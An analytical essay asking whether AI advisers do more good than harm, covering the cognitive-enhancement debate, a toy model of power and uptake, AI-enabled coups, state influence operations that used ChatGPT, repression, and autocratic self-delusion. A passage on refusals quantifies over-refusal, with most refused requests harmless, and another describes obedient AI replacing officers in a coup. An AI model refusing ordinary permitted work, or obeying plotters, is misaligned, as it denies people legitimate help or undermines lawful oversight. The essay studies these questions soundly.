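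An adviser predicts what each option would lead to, and the user decides which result is best. Better understanding and foresight therefore help people get what they want, whatever that is. People who are doing harm without realising it, and would rather not, should stop once they have better predictions. But better predictions will probably help people who know about the harm and accept it to do more of it.

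### The debate about cognitive enhancement

Philosophers were arguing about this before AI advisers existed. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu discussed cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that improve people's thinking. They summed up their argument in five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes in full before attacking them:

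1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as humanity's, some people will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. No way of making people that much more moral exists, or is likely to exist soon.
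5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until such a method arrives.

Persson and Savulescu wanted researchers to look for biological treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought everyone should have to take such treatments if any proved safe and effective.

Harris answers the first claim with examples of people who quickly saved many lives. On a flight to Detroit in December 2009, a passenger overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Vaccines against smallpox and polio have saved about as many lives as those diseases took. Harris also denies that malice is the main danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have global village idiots, and points out that making people kinder would not make them competent. Delaying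 cognitive enhancement would also mean losing lives that faster science could have saved.

Harris's most important reply is that better thinking is a large part of moral improvement. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other people, which education and reasoning can correct. He concludes that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking. If he is right, an adviser that corrects people's factual mistakes will also tend to improve their goals.

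Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that doing harm is easier than doing good. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many, because the people would first have to be in danger. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. They also say Harris misread them, since they had called scientific progress a change for the worse in one respect, not overall. They wanted cognitive enhancement to continue, partly because it might speed up the search for moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

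Persson and Savulescu's best reply to Harris is that knowing what is right does not make people want it enough to do it. Harris admits that people are very bad at doing what they know they should, and more knowledge is unlikely to help someone who already knows. But stronger motives aren't enough either, because a fanatic may be extremely motivated to do good and still be disastrously wrong about what is good. According to Harris's *Moral Blindness* (2016), Persson and Savulescu later distinguished a treatment that ensures people become more moral from one that only makes them more motivated to be moral.

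Whether good AI advisers reduce the risk of disaster depends largely on how much of that risk comes from error and how much from malice. Suppose error causes a disaster in 1% of years and malice does so in 0.2%, and that good advisers would halve the risk from error and double the risk from malice. The total risk would fall from 1.2% to 0.9%. If the risk from malice started at 0.6% instead, the total would rise from 1.6% to 1.7%. On these assumptions, advisers reduce the total risk only if malice initially causes fewer than half as many disasters as error does.

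### Whether malice is rare enough

Qureshi accepts that better tools will sometimes help people do bad things, but guesses that genuinely malicious people are "just not that common". On this view, most harmful decisions are mistakes or failures to coordinate, so AI advisers would prevent more harm than they enabled.

One weakness of this argument is that it is based on the number of malicious people, regardless of how much power each has. A hundred malicious people with no money or followers may do less damage than one who controls an army. Malicious people may also be more common among the powerful than in the general population, since some people seek power to use it against others.

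People can also do harm knowingly without being malicious. A factory owner who dumps waste in the river to avoid buying a filter may wish nobody ill. An adviser might show the owner a cheaper filter, which would support Qureshi's view. If no cheap filter existed, the adviser could help the owner find the weakest regulator. Rivals in an arms race can likewise make each other worse off without malice. So even if malice is rare, better advice could still help people do a good deal of harm more efficiently.

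Some supporters of AI forecasting suggest that developers could limit the damage by asking their best forecasting system whether improving it further would do more harm than good, and stopping if the answer was yes. A related argument is that better forecasts would help AI companies build more powerful systems but would also show them the dangers, including dangers to the companies themselves.

This would be a useful habit for developers who want to avoid harm, but it has several problems. The question concerns long-range strategy, where an adviser's errors are hardest to detect. A correct answer might also come too late, because developers can't recall a model people have already downloaded. And stopping works only if everyone stops. Suppose the right answer is to stop, five developers each ask their own system, and each system has an independent 20% chance of wrongly recommending that its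 developer continue. The chance that at least one gets the wrong answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer who stood to make a fortune might continue even after being correctly advised to stop.

### A model of power, uptake and goals

A simple illustrative model shows how these considerations fit together:

net effect = the sum, over all actors, of power × uptake × agreement with the public good

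Power is how much an actor can change the world. Uptake runs from 0 to 1. Agreement is +1 for goals that fully match the public good and −1 for goals that directly oppose it. In the table, nine well-meaning actors each have a power of 1 and an agreement of +1, and one hostile actor has an agreement of −1. All the numbers are invented.

| Uptake of the nine | Hostile actor's power | Hostile actor's uptake | Good done | Harm done | Net effect |
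|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.15 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.05 | +1.65 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.15 | +1.35 |

In the first row, malice is as rare as Qureshi supposes, and the advisers do more good than harm. In the second, the same hostile actor does more harm than all the others do good, with only 3.5 times the power of any one of them. The third row shows that this depends on uneven uptake, because a hostile actor that used advice no better than the rest would need nine times the power of each of them to cancel out their good.

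Uptake therefore matters as much as motives. Raising the uptake of the nine well-meaning actors from 0.3 to 0.5 does as much good as adding six more with an uptake of 0.3. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect a gap. The US cities left most of their tested nudges unused, largely because they had no established routine for sending the new letters. A small group of plotters has no routine to change and doesn't need anyone else's approval.

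The model leaves out Persson and Savulescu's claim that harm is easier than good. If the same power could do three times as much harm as good, the hostile actor in the first row would do 2.7 units of harm and cancel out the good done by the other nine. But well-meaning actors with good advice might see an attack coming and prevent it, in which case the harm would be smaller than the model suggests. Adding up good and harm also makes little sense if the harm is irreversible, because no later good could make up for it.

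### Strategic advantage and seizing power

Qureshi warns that a group with better forecasting or negotiation tools than everyone else could gain an illegitimate advantage, and in an extreme case seize power. For example, a party planning to stay in office after losing an election would want to know which judges would object, how the army would respond and how long protests would last. Plotters have always had to guess these things, and fear of guessing wrong has probably deterred many.

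Even an excellent plan needs people to carry it out. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman argues that democracies avoid coups partly because each faction expects to do better by following the rules, and partly because a coup needs the cooperation of many people who may refuse. AI could remove the second protection by replacing those people. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient machines replaced 90 of the officers, that chance would rise to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

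An adviser that only recommends actions is much less dangerous in a plotter's hands than a system that also carries them out. But advice can help a plotter introduce such a system. A leader might ask an adviser which jobs to automate first and get an answer that makes financial sense but also happens to remove the people most likely to object.

### Manipulating what other people believe

Covert influence campaigns offer some evidence of how people with hostile aims now use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts OpenAI had banned. The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says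 it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by these employees rather than AI-generated text. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked and to write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one of the most successful tricks. The operators reported that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, a Polish report followed, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

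The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the US-Iran conflict, in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. They also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign at 5 on a six-point scale of impact, its highest rating for any campaign it had disrupted. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the five operations in an earlier OpenAI report scored above 2. The rating doesn't show that AI made the Russian campaign more effective, because the campaign's reach came from real employees, schools and news outlets. OpenAI also thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The sample is biased too, because OpenAI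 can describe only the operators it catches, and the most careful ones may use other models.

The operators seem to have used ChatGPT less for strategic advice than for office work. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and it sometimes helped them deceive those superiors as well as foreigners. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports seemed to exaggerate the campaigns' success with misleading calculations.

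### Repression

A government that wants to silence its critics has to find them, predict what they will do and decide whom to arrest, bribe or ignore. Crude repression takes a lot of resources and makes new enemies, so better foresight could make repression easier to carry out and harder to resist. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* notes that autocrats stay in power partly by suppressing and dividing the independent groups that might hold them to account, such as unions and religious organisations. An adviser could help by working out which concession would split an opposition movement.

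Some evidence suggests that officials already bring such work to chatbots. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. As with the Russian operators, these requests for routine paperwork were the most revealing, and OpenAI took the reports as signs of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

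### Rulers who deceive themselves

AI could also leave autocrats with a worse understanding of their own countries. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) treats political systems as feedback systems, in which a government acts and then tries to find out whether its policy worked. Democracies learn from elections, protests and a free press. Autocrats suppress these sources, so they rely on numbers, which officials learn to manipulate. During China's campaign against rural poverty, for instance, some officials moved people out of their village homes into city apartments to improve the statistics.

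Farrell and his co-authors argue that when a ruler uses machine learning to find out what people think without letting them say it in public, it will often return the ruler's own prejudices as if they were facts. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but police made 60 of last year's 100 political arrests in the eastern one. A system trained on these records sends 60% of the officers there. If arrests depend on where officers look, about 60% of this year's arrests will also be in the east, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction. People in the eastern district could protest or sue in a democracy, but in an autocracy, protesting might add to the arrests.

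Censorship causes a similar problem. When a system removes complaints from social media before anyone important reads them, the ruler loses a warning that a policy is failing.

Shulman describes how AI advice could delude the rulers who use it. Suppose a ruling party scores its members on loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. Members who sincerely believe the party line score higher than those who pretend, so the AI encourages real belief, even when the line changes. The most loyal members rise to the top, and eventually the people the system has deluded most run the country. Competition to seem more loyal than one's colleagues could speed this up. Shulman contrasts this with the Soviet Union, where Mikhail Gorbachev became leader while thinking that much of the system was terrible.

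*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how a perfectly rational dictator can end up badly informed, even without AI. In the model, repression reduces the immediate threat to the dictator but makes losing power more dangerous, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Bad policy then becomes more likely because the people who could have prevented it are gone or have no influence.

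An AI adviser might break this cycle, since it has no career to protect and could tell a dictator things no minister would dare to say. Farrell and his co-authors wrote before chatbots were widely used, and mostly had in mind systems that sort data and make predictions from it. A modern LLM can also read the foreign press and point out that the arrest records are misleading. Whether this would help a ruler depends on whether the ruler allows frank advice and whether the AI's information is accurate. A regime could try to reserve a truthful AI for the leadership and give everyone else one that repeats the official line, but the officials who write the leadership's reports would then be using the second system, and their reports could still be distorted.

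Honest advice can keep an autocrat from making harmful mistakes, but it can also help them do the harm they intend. A deluded autocrat may be worse at holding on to power, but can do enormous damage in the meantime. Farrell and his co-authors think Russia based its invasion of Ukraine on a wrong assessment of Ukrainian morale and its own army. Better advice might have prevented that war, but it might also have made the same government better at everything else it was doing.

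### Wide access and its costs

Qureshi supports wide access, arguing that the most powerful actors will otherwise have better tools than everyone else. In the illustrative model, wide access should help by increasing the well-meaning majority's uptake of advice.

Wide access also gives advice to people with hostile goals. If it raised the uptake of the nine well-meaning actors from 0.3 to 0.4, it would add 0.9 units of good. But if it also reached one more hostile actor with a power of 1 and an uptake of 0.9, the 0.9 units of added harm would cancel that gain. Access doesn't guarantee uptake, and a city council may leave a free subscription unused while a criminal group with the same subscription has a strong reason to learn how to use it.

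Developers could instead withhold advisers from particular users. Shulman gives the example of refusing to supply North Korea with powerful models that would write propaganda for its population. He accepts that this fails once very advanced models are free to download, since dictatorships can get them too. Withholding a model from a country would also deprive its citizens of an adviser that might contradict the propaganda.

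### Advisers that refuse or raise other people's interests

An AI adviser can refuse to help a saboteur, unlike a drug that improves the saboteur's thinking, which is the kind of enhancement that Persson and Savulescu feared. ChatGPT, for example, refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister. But a single refusal may achieve little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work, so someone refused by one adviser can ask another.

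Refusals also affect innocent people, because harmful and harmless requests often look the same. For example, an engineer and a saboteur might both ask which section of a levee is weakest. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and an adviser refuses 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It refuses 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the requests it refuses are harmless. A stricter adviser would refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

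Someone also has to decide which goals are unacceptable. If AI companies decide, they gain a kind of political power. They could refuse to help a dictator suppress dissent, but they could also refuse to help a regulator investigate them. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists the concentration of authority in model providers among the dangers of bringing AI into public institutions.

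Shulman wants AI systems in armies and police forces to refuse to take part in coups, much as human soldiers must refuse illegal orders. He suggests requiring broad support, such as a supermajority, to change the rules these systems follow, so that one faction can't write them for itself. Different parties should also be able to check that the systems comply. He also suggests rapid review by the courts and perhaps more frequent elections. These measures would take a lot of political foresight, and he expects great resistance to them. They could also slow a legitimate government's response to an emergency if a system mistook a lawful order for part of a coup.

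A milder approach is for the adviser to help but mention other people's interests. Forethought proposes that advisers flag an important ethical consideration when the user seems to have missed it, without applying pressure. If a mayor asked for the cheapest place to release floodwater, the adviser would answer and add that the water would reach a village downstream. This leaves the decision with the mayor and is easy for other people to accept. It would prevent harm that people cause by overlooking something, which is most harm if Qureshi is right, but it would not stop a mayor who already knew about the village. Users may also find the reminders annoying, or suspect that the adviser has an agenda, and switch to an adviser that doesn't give them.

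### Choosing tools that favour defence

Qureshi also advises people who build these tools to consider how each one might be misused, and to prefer those that are more robust to misuse. For example, a public flood warning helps households escape but gives a saboteur little information beyond the weather forecast. A tool that writes persuasive messages for each household could also help with an evacuation, but it would work just as well for an influence campaign.

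Many tools are harder to classify as helpful or harmful. A system that lets two governments verify each other's promises could prevent an arms race, but it could also help plotters overcome their mutual suspicion, which is one of the things that usually stops them. Builders who avoid all such tools would give up some of the most valuable ones, and less careful builders might make them anyway.

Restricting who can use a tool may be more practical than not building it. The river town could publish its flood warnings and let only its engineers see the survey of weak points in the levee. The saboteur would then have to guess which section to attack, but residents couldn't check whether the engineers had repaired the right section.
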